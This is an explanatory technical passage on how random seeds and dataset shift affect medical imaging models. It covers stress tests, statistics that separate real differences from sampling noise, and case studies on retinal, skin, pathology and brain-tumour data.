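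AUC depends on how difficult the cases are, though not on prevalence. A model's AUC may be higher at one hospital just because many patients there are young adults with clear lungs, who are easy to distinguish from patients with pneumonia.

To match the cohorts, Stammel and colleagues divided patients by pneumonia status and four age groups, which gives eight strata. They then drew images at random from the new scanner so that each stratum had the same share as in the in-domain test set. If pₛ is the share that stratum s has in the in-domain set and nₛ is the number of images available from the new scanner, the largest possible matched cohort is

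N = the smallest value of nₛ / pₛ over all strata

The scarcest kind of patient therefore limits the size of the whole cohort. The make with few pneumonia cases had 10,837 test images, of which 216 showed pneumonia. At a prevalence of 6.1%, 216 cases are enough for a cohort of about 3,540 images. Matching on age as well left 2,542 images, less than a quarter of the original number, of which 153 showed pneumonia.

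Matching balances only the variables the team has recorded. The new hospital's patients may still have milder disease, or its radiologists may use different criteria for pneumonia. A matched cohort also doesn't represent the new hospital's actual patients, so the team should report the unmatched result too. In the example above, a hospital with a prevalence of 2% needs to know that six out of seven alarms will be false, even if the model has no fault.

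When a full external cohort isn't available, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) suggest a "Challenge Dataset", a small set of cases that a site selects by hand before deployment, including many uncommon and clinically important ones. It can expose a dangerous weakness with relatively few images. A model's average score on the set doesn't estimate its performance on ordinary patients, because the set deliberately over-represents difficult cases.

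### Simple perturbations and their severity

Changing the brightness, contrast or sharpness of existing images takes almost no effort, requires no new labels, and keeps the patients the same. The difficulty is choosing the size of the change. Stammel and colleagues note that a weak perturbation may have no measurable effect, while a strong one may create images that no scanner would produce. The right level probably also differs between perturbations, datasets and models.

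Testing a perturbation at several severities is more informative than testing it at one, because a single badly chosen level can hide a real difference between models that have the same validation score but were trained from different seeds. A very mild perturbation harms none of them, and a very severe one reduces them all to guessing. To judge which severities are realistic, the team can measure, for example, how much brightness varies among images from several hospitals, and then check whether the model fails inside or outside that range.

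Perturbations also lose their value when they resemble changes the model saw in training. Developers routinely alter training images at random (augmentation) so that the model learns to ignore such changes. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) trained a new bone-age model with the same augmentations it used in its stress test. The new model's average error was 5.6 months, compared with 6.8 for the competition winner. This is good evidence that augmentation works for those changes, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a change its developers had not anticipated.

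Stress tests are more realistic when they simulate the physics of a scan. *Robustness Testing Against CT Degradation* (2024) adds noise, streaks from metal implants, and the effects of patient movement to CT images. A hospital can apply the method to a small set of its own expert-labelled scans without access to the model's internals.

### Generated images

A new scanner doesn't change every part of an image in the same way, so a uniform brightness filter can't fully reproduce its effect. A generative model can learn from examples how images from two scanners differ, then take a patient's X-ray from one scanner and generate the image the other might have produced.

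Editing one feature of an image may change others too. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues simulate changes in chest X-rays with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. They warn that earlier editing methods learned false associations because diseases and their treatments appear together in the training data. An instruction to remove a pneumothorax could then also remove the chest drain, which would spoil a test meant to separate the two.

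An edited image can look realistic to a person and still cause a model to make errors. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) used a general-purpose image generator to redraw only the parts of hand X-rays with no diagnostic value. The average error of a bone-age model rose from 6.26 to 30.11 months. In a stress test, testers might have blamed the model for faults introduced by the generator. A useful control is to run each image through the generator without requesting any changes and check whether the predictions stay the same.

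Stammel and colleagues checked most directly whether such tests predict real results. Their generator is a deep structural causal model, which combines a neural network with an assumed diagram of what causes what. In the diagram for chest X-rays, the scanner and the patient's recorded sex both influence the image but not each other. For mammograms, the scanner is the only cause.

The network compresses an image into hidden variables and learns to rebuild it from these variables plus the known attributes. To produce a counterfactual, it computes the hidden variables for a real image, changes one attribute (such as "Philips" to "IDC"), and rebuilds the image with the hidden variables unchanged, which is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

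The team trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images, and to assign mammograms from EMBED, which has more than 290,000 images, to one of four categories of breast density. For each task, they trained three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16) with three seeds each. On PadChest, they trained each model on images from a single scanner make or a single sex, then tested it on matched images from the other make or sex. On EMBED, they trained all nine models on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others.

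For every model, the team compared the change in performance on real images from the new group with the change on counterfactual images. It did the same for five simple perturbations (gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur), each at one fixed severity beyond the usual range of augmentation. The table shows how well the changes agreed. Pearson's r measures how closely they follow a straight line, and Kendall's τ measures how well their rankings match.

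| Real change | Counterfactual images: r | Best perturbation: r | Counterfactual images: τ | Best perturbation: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less |
| Chest X-ray, both together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mammogram, scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower |

Counterfactual images also predicted whether performance would rise or fall. The predicted direction was correct for every combination of model and scanner change on chest X-rays, for 96% on mammograms, and for 83% when recorded sex changed.

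Counterfactual images predicted the size of the change less reliably. For the chest X-ray scanner change that reduced performance, their estimate was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best perturbation. For the opposite change, which improved performance, blur did just as well (0.031 against 0.032). On mammograms from the Senograph 2000D scanner, counterfactual images underestimated a substantial drop in AUC. Their error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 for gamma correction.

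These results apply to scanners represented in the generator's training data. Stammel and colleagues included images from every scanner in the study, even those new to the classifiers, but left out diagnostic labels and the test patients. A hospital could use the method for a scanner with plenty of unlabelled images, but not for one that has just come onto the market.

The assumed diagram may also be wrong. It has no link between scanner and disease, yet pneumonia was three times as common in images from one make of scanner as in images from the other. A generator trained on such data might add or remove faint signs of pneumonia when it changes the scanner. Stammel and colleagues caution that changing the recorded sex may also alter related features of the image, and they list review by radiologists as future work.

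The correlations are hard to use for choosing between tied models, mainly because they pool architectures, seeds and directions of change. The chest X-ray scanner experiment has 18 models, nine trained on each make of scanner, which form 153 pairs. A τ of 0.49 means that the counterfactual test put 114 pairs in the right order and 39 in the wrong one. But performance fell in one direction of scanner change and rose in the other, and the test predicted both. If that was true of every model, all 81 pairs with one model from each make must have been in the right order. Among the 72 pairs that faced the same scanner change, the test would then have ordered 33 correctly and 39 incorrectly, which is no better than chance.

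The recorded-sex experiment looks better, with at least 49 of 72 pairs correct by the same arithmetic, but most of these pairs compare different architectures. Only 18 compare two seeds of one architecture under the same change, and the study doesn't report those results separately. A team could reasonably use counterfactual images to decide which scanner to test with a real cohort, but it would still need real cases from that scanner to choose between seeds.

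## Telling real differences between models from sampling noise

Ten models tested on 300 X-rays from a new hospital will almost never get ten identical scores. Part of the gap between the best and the worst may come from real differences in how well the models perform on that hospital's patients. The rest comes from which 300 X-rays happened to be in the test, and would change with another 300. A team needs to separate these two sources before it calls its pipeline underspecified or picks the model with the highest score.

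### Three checks on a set of tied models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* examines how much stress-test results vary between models, whether the in-domain score predicts this variation, and whether the differences are systematic.

To measure how much the models differ, the team takes the ratio of the between-seed standard deviation on the stress test to that on in-domain data. This ratio is easy to misread when the two test sets differ in size or difficulty, because sampling noise spreads the scores of equally good models further apart on a small or hard test set.

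To test whether in-domain scores predict stress-test scores, the team correlates the two across models. The same check can reveal that the tolerance for counting models as tied was too loose. A weak correlation among a few models is little evidence either way. Two unrelated scores give a correlation beyond ±0.63 one time in twenty with ten models, and beyond ±0.28 equally often with fifty.

A difference between models is systematic if it would appear again on new cases from the same source. The simplest way to check is to randomly split the stress-test cases in half, score every model on both halves, and see whether the models that did well on one half also did well on the other.

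With 50,000 test images, a difference of a tenth of a point between models may be systematic but too small to matter to a clinic. Even a four-point difference may be due to chance if the test set has only 300 images.

### Why equally good models get different scores

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, ran the split-half check on 60,000 training runs of a small image classifier. The runs used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and differed only in their seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

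Almost none of the difference between runs carried over from one half of the test images to the other. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half wasn't above average on the second.

A run's mistakes on different test images are nearly independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each run therefore behaves as if it tossed a separate, biased coin for every image, so some runs score higher than others by chance.

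This gives a formula for how much spread to expect from luck. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get case i wrong, and n the number of test cases. If errors are independent, the variance of the error rate across runs is

chance variance = (1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

A case adds the most to the sum, 0.25, when half the runs get it wrong, and adds nothing when all the runs get it right or all get it wrong. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

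He also proves that the variance seen on a test set is, on average, an overestimate of the true variance, meaning the variance that would remain with an unlimited supply of test cases from the same source. Subtracting the chance part corrects for this:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − chance variance)

This correction lowers the standard deviation from 0.149 to 0.033 points for CIFAR-10 and from 0.118 to 0.034 points for 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. So on data like the training data, the seed affected which images a model got wrong but had little effect on how many.

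Models can differ by more than sampling noise even without any change in the data. When Jordan stopped the CIFAR-10 runs after four passes through the training images, the formula predicted a spread of 0.22 points from sampling noise alone, but the actual spread was 0.56, so most of it was real. He also fine-tuned two versions of BERT, a language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same. The smaller version had a spread of 0.80 points on the test set, of which he attributes 0.21 to real differences. The larger version had a spread of 2.24 points, of which he attributes 2.08 to real differences. Medical pipelines often resemble the BERT experiment, in that they fine-tune a large model and test it on a modest number of cases, so a team can't assume that its own spread is mostly noise because that was true of the longer CIFAR-10 runs.

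Even the CIFAR-10 runs showed predictive multiplicity. After long training, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Jordan got almost as much disagreement, 5.14%, by keeping the seed fixed and multiplying one starting weight by 1.001.

### A worked example: 3,700 cases and 300 cases

Suppose that for a fifth of the cases, each model has a 50% chance of being right, depending on its seed (e = 0.5), and that every model gets the rest right. Each of the uncertain cases adds 0.25 to the sum, so the sum is 0.2n × 0.25 = 0.05n and the chance variance is 0.05/n. The standard deviation from chance alone is then √(0.05/3,700), or about 0.37 percentage points, with 3,700 in-domain test cases, and √(0.05/300), or about 1.3 points, with 300 external cases.

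The spread in scores would be three and a half times as wide on the external set as on the in-domain set, even though no model is truly better than another on either set. Anyone who looked only at that ratio would mistakenly report underspecification.

Now suppose ten models have an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points. What this means depends on the number of cases:

| | 3,700 cases | 300 cases |
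|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from chance alone | 0.37 points | 1.29 points |
| Typical gap between best and worst of ten equally good models | 1.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Estimated true standard deviation if the observed one is 1.5 | 1.45 points | 0.76 points |

The estimate of 0.76 for the small set is unreliable. With ten seeds, the 95% interval for an observed standard deviation of 1.5 is about 1.0 to 2.7, and the 1.29 expected from chance is well within that range. For the large set, the lower end of the interval is nearly three times the standard deviation expected from chance.

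A team with only a few seeds has to estimate each eᵢ from those same runs, which makes the estimated chance variance slightly too small. Multiplying it by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of models, removes this bias. For ten models the factor is 10/9.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, Jordan shows that the chance variance is roughly the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases. This holds if the runs are calibrated as a group, so that, for example, about 30% of the cases that 30% of runs call positive are in fact positive. In 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the formula explained 99.6% of the variation in spread between tasks. In the example above, the average error rate is 10%, and the square root of 0.10/(2 × 300) gives the same 1.29 points. This shortcut is useful for planning how many test cases to collect. On data from a new hospital, the calibration condition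 may fail, so the case-by-case formula is safer.

The case-by-case formula also shows that chance cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.5/√n, even if every case were a coin flip. This limit is 2.9 percentage points for 300 cases, 0.8 for 3,700 and 0.22 for 50,000. If the cases are independent, a spread well above the limit must include real differences between models.

Medical cases often aren't independent. Predictions for two photographs of the same patient's eyes, or for forty slices from one CT scan, tend to be right or wrong together, so chance produces a wider spread than the formulas give. Counting patients instead of images avoids most of the problem. The formulas also apply only to metrics that average over cases, such as accuracy or a bone-age model's average error in months. The AUC compares pairs of patients, so it needs a different method.

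### What happens on shifted data

The fifty ImageNet classifiers that D'Amour and Heller describe varied much more on some kinds of damaged photographs than on ordinary ones, and chance cannot explain the difference. The damaged set, ImageNet-C, uses the same 50,000 photographs as the ordinary validation set, so chance could account for a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, however hard the images are to recognise. Jordan's ResNet-18 models, which are smaller, had a standard deviation of 0.118 points on the undamaged photographs. Ten times that would be 1.18 points, more than five times the most that chance could produce.

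Other shifts call for the full calculation. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their fifty models on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Jordan used it as well, as one of four additional test sets for his 1,000 ImageNet models, and estimated the true between-seed standard deviation on each:

| Test set | Contents | True standard deviation |
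|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Photographs from the training source | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected to match the originals | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, drawings and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 points |

As Jordan stresses, his finding that seeds hardly matter does not hold on shifted data. The real spread in accuracy between runs is more than seven times as wide on sketches as on the validation photographs. He calculates that 50 runs will on average include a pair whose true accuracies on sketches differ by more than one percentage point. He leaves open why the variance appears with the shift.

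A one-point difference is small compared with the differences of several points that some kinds of damage cause, and a clinic might accept it. The models' rankings on different test sets matter more for choosing a model, and they hardly agree. Accuracy on ImageNet-R explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, probably because both contain many sketch-like images. For every other pair of test sets, accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on the other. For ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, the figure was 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.34). By analogy, a team that picks the best of its tied models on one new scanner has little reason to expect that model to be the best on a different one.

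More recent experiments show that the variation between models depends heavily on what a team measures. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. For 100 digits per network, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change to the pixels within a set limit could alter the network's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. At one limit, the share of digits with a successful proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

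With 100 test images, chance could produce at most 5 points, so these differences are real. The split-half check supports this, with a correlation above 0.96 between results on the first 50 digits and the last 50.

The results for their other task, recognising frost in images of the surface of Mars, are less clear. At five of the six limits, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which can't be clearly distinguished from sampling noise with ten seeds. At the sixth, it was 11.8 points, more than sampling noise would explain. The correlation between halves was weak (the paper gives its lowest value as 0.31 in one place and 0.46 in another). Le and Cao doubt that more test data would reduce the variance. They are probably right about the digits, but for most of the Mars results, a larger test set would show whether the models really differ.

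*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran a language-model fine-tuning recipe with new seeds, keeping the data, settings and benchmark the same. Results varied between runs roughly twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. That error bar covers only the choice of test questions. Independent errors can't produce a wider spread than that, so at least some of the variation between runs must be real.

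*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is reliable. Variance across five seeds stayed low, though it rose with larger shifts, as in Jordan's experiment. Averaging over several datasets reduced it considerably, as would happen if a seed's deviation from the average on one dataset had little relation to its deviation on another. Shifted data can widen real differences between models, but the amount has to be measured for each pipeline.

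### Permutation tests and equal-size subsamples

A permutation test compares the observed spread with the spread that would arise if the models were interchangeable. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and D'Amour and colleagues used such tests both for their ImageNet models and for groups of patients with different skin types. To find out whether a set of models really differs on one test set, a team can arrange the results in a grid with one row per case and one column per model, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then:

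1. Calculate each model's accuracy and the standard deviation across models.
2. Shuffle the ones and zeros within every row, separately for each row. A case that three of ten models got wrong still has three wrong answers, but they now belong to three random models.
3. Calculate the standard deviation across the shuffled columns.
4. Repeat the shuffling 9,999 times.
5. Count how many shuffled grids have a standard deviation at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

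Shuffling within rows preserves each case's difficulty and breaks only the link between a model's result on one case and its results on the others. The variance between models' scores, averaged over the shuffled grids, equals the chance variance from Jordan's formula, including the correction for a small number of models. The test also shows how far the variance can differ from that average by chance.

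In the worked example, the observed standard deviation across ten models is 1.5 points. With 300 cases, the p-value would be about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the spread. With 3,700 cases, probably none of the shuffled grids would reach 1.5 points, and the p-value would then be 0.0001, the lowest possible with 9,999 shuffles.

With only two models, the procedure becomes an exact version of McNemar's test, because shuffling a row changes nothing unless the models disagree.

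To test differences in AUC, the team can put predicted risks in the grid instead of ones and zeros. It should first convert each model's risks to ranks. Otherwise, a model that gives everybody slightly higher risks would distort the shuffled columns. If patients have several images each, the team should shuffle each patient's images as a unit.

To test whether the models vary more in one subgroup than in the rest of the test set, the team keeps each patient's row intact and shuffles the subgroup labels among patients instead. If 300 of 4,000 patients have dark skin, each shuffle picks a random 300 patients, and the team calculates how much scores on that group vary between models. The p-value is again based on how often a random group shows at least as much variation as the real one.

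Equal-size subsampling lets a team compare the spread between models on an external dataset with their spread on a larger in-domain one. To compare 300 external cases with 3,700 in-domain ones, the team draws 300 in-domain cases at random without replacement, calculates the standard deviation of the models' scores, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then compares the standard deviation on the external set with those 1,000 values. For the AUC, each subsample should also contain as many patients with the disease as the external set, because the AUC is noisier when there are few patients with or without the disease.

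In-domain subsamples of the same size as the external set may still be easier. Suppose each model's answer is a coin flip on 40% of the external cases, compared with 20% in-domain. The standard deviation from chance on 300 external cases is then 1.8 points, while the standard deviations on the in-domain subsamples centre on about 1.3. With ten models, a typical external result would exceed about 96% of the subsamples, and the team might wrongly conclude that the models differ in quality at the new hospital. The within-row shuffle avoids this error because it uses the external cases themselves.

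Both findings can matter to a clinic. If the subsampling test finds a difference and the within-row shuffle doesn't, more of the new hospital's patients get a result that depends on the seed. But no model is better for them overall, so choosing another seed would only move the errors to different patients.

If a test includes randomness, such as rotating each image by a random angle, the same model can get a different score each time, so this variation also needs to be measured. *The FID Lottery* (2026) separated it from differences between trained image generators by scoring each model repeatedly, using a measure of how closely a batch of generated images resembles real ones. The variation between repeated scores of one model stayed the same whichever kinds of randomness the training runs included. The range between the models' average scores fell from about 1.7 when all of those kinds varied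 to under 0.9 in the most restricted condition. Scoring one classifier ten times with new random rotations takes minutes and shows how much of the spread comes from the test.

With many stress tests, some p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance. Naming the most important tests in advance and rechecking surprising results on new cases both limit this problem.

### If better models usually do better everywhere

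A common objection to this line of work is that in-domain accuracy predicts performance elsewhere quite well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and photographs of wild animals. Models with higher in-domain accuracy generally had higher accuracy on the shifted data too, and plotting one against the other gave points close to a line. The pattern held across architectures, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. If it also held across hospitals, a developer could just choose the model with the best validation score.

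*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes a trend between in-domain and shifted accuracy across different kinds of model, but no trend among models that differ only in seed. Both findings can hold, mostly because the two groups differ in how widely their in-domain accuracy varies. Different architectures may be twenty points apart in in-domain accuracy. Tied models have almost the same in-domain accuracy, so the remaining difference between them is how their shifted accuracy scatters around the trend line.

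Suppose that each extra point of in-domain accuracy goes with one extra point on shifted data. If the in-domain accuracies of different architectures have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their shifted accuracies scatter around this trend by 1 point, the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.98. It is much lower among models that differ only in their random seed. In Jordan's figures for ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, the true in-domain accuracies of such models have a standard deviation of 0.034 points, so the trend can explain only 0.034 of the 0.257 points of spread on sketches, and the correlation is about 0.13. Developers see only the measured in-domain accuracies, whose standard deviation of 0.118 points is mostly due to chance, and this reduces the correlation to about 0.04.

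Among Jordan's 1,000 models, the correlation between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch scores was statistically significant but explained less than 1% of the variation. Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take several thousand runs. A validation score can therefore be a good reason to prefer one architecture to a much weaker one, yet be nearly useless for choosing between two seeds of the same architecture.

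The line doesn't fit every dataset well. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some kinds of artificial image damage and for Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals. Camelyon17 is the only medical dataset among their main examples, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the general pattern to clinics.

Teney and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds in *Predicting is not Understanding* that in-domain performance can't select the best model for shifted data without further assumptions. Photographs of birds usually show natural surroundings and photographs of cars usually show streets, so a model can score well in-domain using either the object or the background, but only the object helps with a bird in a street. The right cue also depends on the task. Shape matters more than texture for recognising birds, but they note that texture could matter more for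 outlining structures in medical images.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) report real datasets on which models with better in-domain performance did worse on shifted data. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this by comparing only models trained and selected for in-domain accuracy, which leaves out models that give up a little of that accuracy for better performance on shifted data.

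Surgical ink on suspicious moles could cause such a reversal. Suppose several skin cancer models rely on the ink to different degrees. The models that use it most would score highest at the clinics that supplied the training images, but would raise the most false alarms at a clinic that marks harmless moles as often as melanomas. A developer who broke a near-tie by choosing the top validation score would then tend to pick one of the worst models for that clinic, so the prediction check should include the sign of the correlation as well as its strength.

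## Medical imaging: new cameras, skin types, scanners and hospitals

Hospitals regularly replace cameras and scanners, so a model has to keep working when the equipment changes. Retraining experiments show that the random seed can affect how well a model works on new equipment, but the size of the effect varies greatly between imaging tasks. The best-known experiment, from 2020, used photographs of the retina.

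### A retinal camera missing from the training data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes a research pipeline for detecting two diabetic eye diseases: retinopathy, which damages the small blood vessels of the retina, and macular oedema, a swelling at its centre. The team trained ten models that differed only in their random initialisation at fine-tuning, then compared their AUCs on images from different types of camera, including a fifth type absent from the training data. The standard test set had 3,712 images, and the fifth-camera set had 287.

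The ten models performed almost equally well on the standard test set, but their AUCs varied more on images from the new camera. To test whether chance could explain this, the team used a z-test, which divides a difference by its standard error, and got 2.47. If the seed mattered no more on the new camera than on the standard test set, a value at least this high would occur about seven times in a thousand (one-sided p = 0.007).

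This comparison needs care because the two test sets differ in size. As in the earlier example with 3,700 and 300 cases, sampling noise alone would spread the scores of equally good models more widely on the smaller set, here by a factor of about 3.6 if the images in both sets were equally hard. The z-test is convincing only to the extent that it accounts for this noise. Shuffling the models' ranked predictions within each of the 287 images would be a more direct check.

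Models can also differ in calibration, which AUC does not measure. The team compared the calibration of two of the ten models and found that it was similar on the known cameras but different on the new one. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose predicted risk is above 30%. If one model gives systematically higher risks to images from the new camera, the clinic will refer more patients with that model than with the other, even if both rank the patients in the same order and so have the same AUC. The clinic would not find this difference by testing the models on the old cameras.

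Ten models form 45 pairs, so a single pair shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. Calibration estimates from 287 images are also rough, because dividing the images evenly into ten bands of predicted risk leaves only about 29 in each. If the true share of patients with the disease in one band is 30%, the observed share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 47%.

More recent work on retinal images has found drops in performance that retraining with a new seed would be unlikely to fix. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026) tested six glaucoma-screening models on four public collections of retinal photographs, and repeated training with five seeds. A pipeline that combined a neural network with hand-designed image features had an average AUC of 0.897 on held-out images from the same collection as the training data, but only 0.580, not far above chance,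 when the training and test images came from different collections.

The collections also differ in disease prevalence and grading standards, so the cameras may explain only part of the drop. But with an average that low, the typical model fails, and a team that looked only at the spread between seeds could miss the problem, because ten useless models that all score 0.58 would show no spread. Alhasson and colleagues conclude that none of the six models was fit for use at a new site without validation or recalibration there.

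### Skin conditions by skin type

In their other imaging experiment, the 2020 team used a pipeline that recognises common skin conditions from photographs. They again trained ten models with different seeds and compared the models' accuracy across patients' Fitzpatrick skin types. The Fitzpatrick scale runs from type I, very fair skin that burns easily, to type VI, the darkest skin, which rarely burns.

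Overall accuracy was stable across seeds. The team used permutation tests to check whether accuracy varied more within particular skin types than chance would explain. The p-values were 0.29 for type II, 0.54 for type III and 0.03 for type IV.

Only the result for type IV has a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05, and it is weak evidence. If the seed made no extra difference for any of the three skin types, at least one of three independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 9% of the time. The team ran four exploratory tests, including the z-test for the new retinal camera. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by four, which raises the result for type IV from 0.03 to 0.12. The result for the retinal camera rises from 0.007 to 0.028, which is still below 0.05.

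D'Amour and Heller present the skin result as similar to the retinal one, but these p-values don't support that. They also note that the skin types are uncertain. Laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from existing photographs and may have mislabelled some patients. Random mislabelling makes the groups look more alike, so it could have hidden a real difference. The experiment is a good reason to check accuracy by skin type across several seeds, but a conclusive test would need more reliable labels and probably more patients of each type.

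### Calibration in vision-language models

*MVC-Bench* offers more recent evidence that calibration can depend on the seed. Its experiments with medical vision-language models include grading diabetic retinopathy. In the basic setup, the network stays frozen, and training uses 16 examples per class to adjust only a prompt, a short series of numbers that replaces the words around the name of each diagnosis.

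The benchmark measures calibration by expected calibration error. To calculate it, the benchmark sorts predictions into 20 bands by the model's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. The standard deviations mentioned earlier, 0.25 for a BioMedCLIP variant and 2.49 for a MedCLIP variant, are in percentage points of this error. Other models fell in between, with 0.47 for PLIP, 0.49 for a general-purpose CLIP model and 1.45 for CLIP with a different tuning method, MaPLe.

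For MedCLIP, this spread is large compared with its average calibration error on retinal images, which was 6.7 points. One run could easily come out near 4 and another near 9. BioMedCLIP averaged 3.9 points and varied little between runs. Both models were pre-trained on medical data, so medical pre-training alone doesn't make calibration stable. *MVC-Bench* suggests that BioMedCLIP is better calibrated on average because it learned from a much broader collection of images and text, but it is unclear whether this also explains its stability.

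Three seeds per model are too few to be sure the contrast is real. If all five models had the same true spread and normally distributed scores, the largest standard deviation would still be at least ten times the smallest about one time in ten, and the ratio here is almost exactly ten. MedCLIP variants also looked unstable by two other measures of calibration error, but these add little independent evidence if they come from the same runs.

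Moving to images from another source had a much larger effect than changing the seed. On retinal images from collections not used in training, the average calibration error rose to 15.1 points for BioMedCLIP and 24.0 for MedCLIP. In-domain results were also a poor predictor of which calibration method would do best elsewhere. For 30 combinations of model and dataset, *MVC-Bench* ranked seven methods by in-domain error and by error on shifted data. Kendall's τ between the two rankings averaged −0.06, and none of the 30 cases showed a statistically significant positive relationship. This comparison covers calibration methods rather than seeds, but a developer who picks the seed with the best in-domain calibration should still check that the advantage lasts on images from the new site.

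### Tissue slides from other hospitals

Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so slides of the same disease from two hospitals can look different. On Camelyon17, the tissue images used in the diversity-training experiments, changing the seed of an ordinary linear classifier barely changed its accuracy at new hospitals.

The small spread between seeds showed only that ordinary training kept finding the same weak solution, since diversity training on the same features found models that did much better there.

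The random seed can affect results more when a whole network is trained on Camelyon17. But if accuracy already varies by several percentage points between seeds on held-out slides from the training hospitals, the models don't have the same validation score, and a similar spread at a new hospital would be poor evidence of underspecification.

*Nanopath* is a recent case in which the seed made little difference. It starts with a network trained on ordinary photographs and trains it further on up to a million small images cut from tissue slides, which takes about an hour on one GPU. The network then stays frozen while small classifiers use its features for a range of medical tasks. The overall score had a standard deviation of about 0.002 between seeds. By comparison, six successive training recipes raised the score from 0.628 to 0.668 on the project's original set of tests.

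The small spread is weaker evidence of how results would vary at new hospitals than it might seem, because the score averages many tests, which cancels out much of the variation in each one. In the project's current version, the score covers tissue classification on 12 datasets, outlining cells and tissue types, and predicting disease progression, mutations and survival.

A robustness measure of how much the hospital affects the features makes up only 15% of the score. It compares how close together the network places images of the same kind of tissue with how close together it places images from the same hospital. If a new seed reduced this measure by 0.02, the overall score would fall by 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003, less than the 0.004 that the project treats as a reliable change. So a team that cares about new hospitals should calculate the spread between seeds separately for this measure.

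### Brain tumours in scans from Spain and Nigeria

Kaşkaya and Şen (2026) found both a large and a small effect of the seed in the same set of scans. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems for outlining gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. The first is a two-stage pipeline in which a detector draws a box around the tumour on each slice of the scan, and SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation model, outlines the tumour inside the box. The second, MedSAM3 with a small trained add-on called an adapter, has no detector and is instead given the name of the region to outline.

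Kaşkaya and Şen trained the detector and the adapter on BraTS2020, a public collection of brain scans from 19 institutions. They tested both systems on 24 other patients from that collection, 39 patients from a hospital in Spain, and 95 BraTS-Africa patients scanned at several centres in Nigeria. They scored each predicted outline against a reference outline using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two outlines' sizes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

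They scored both the whole tumour, which includes abnormal tissue around the main mass, and the tumour core inside it. To measure the effect of the seed, they trained the whole-tumour detector with two seeds, and the core detector and the adapter with three each. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average Dice across seeds.

| System and region | BraTS2020 (24 patients) | Spain (39 patients) | Nigeria (95 patients) |
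|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, whole tumour (2 seeds) | less than 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Pipeline, tumour core (3 seeds) | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Detector-free, whole tumour (3 seeds) | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Detector-free, tumour core (3 seeds) | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The seed had little effect on whole-tumour segmentation. Retraining the detector with a different seed changed the pipeline's average Dice on the Nigerian scans by 0.016, which is too little to overcome the detector-free system's lead of about 0.13.

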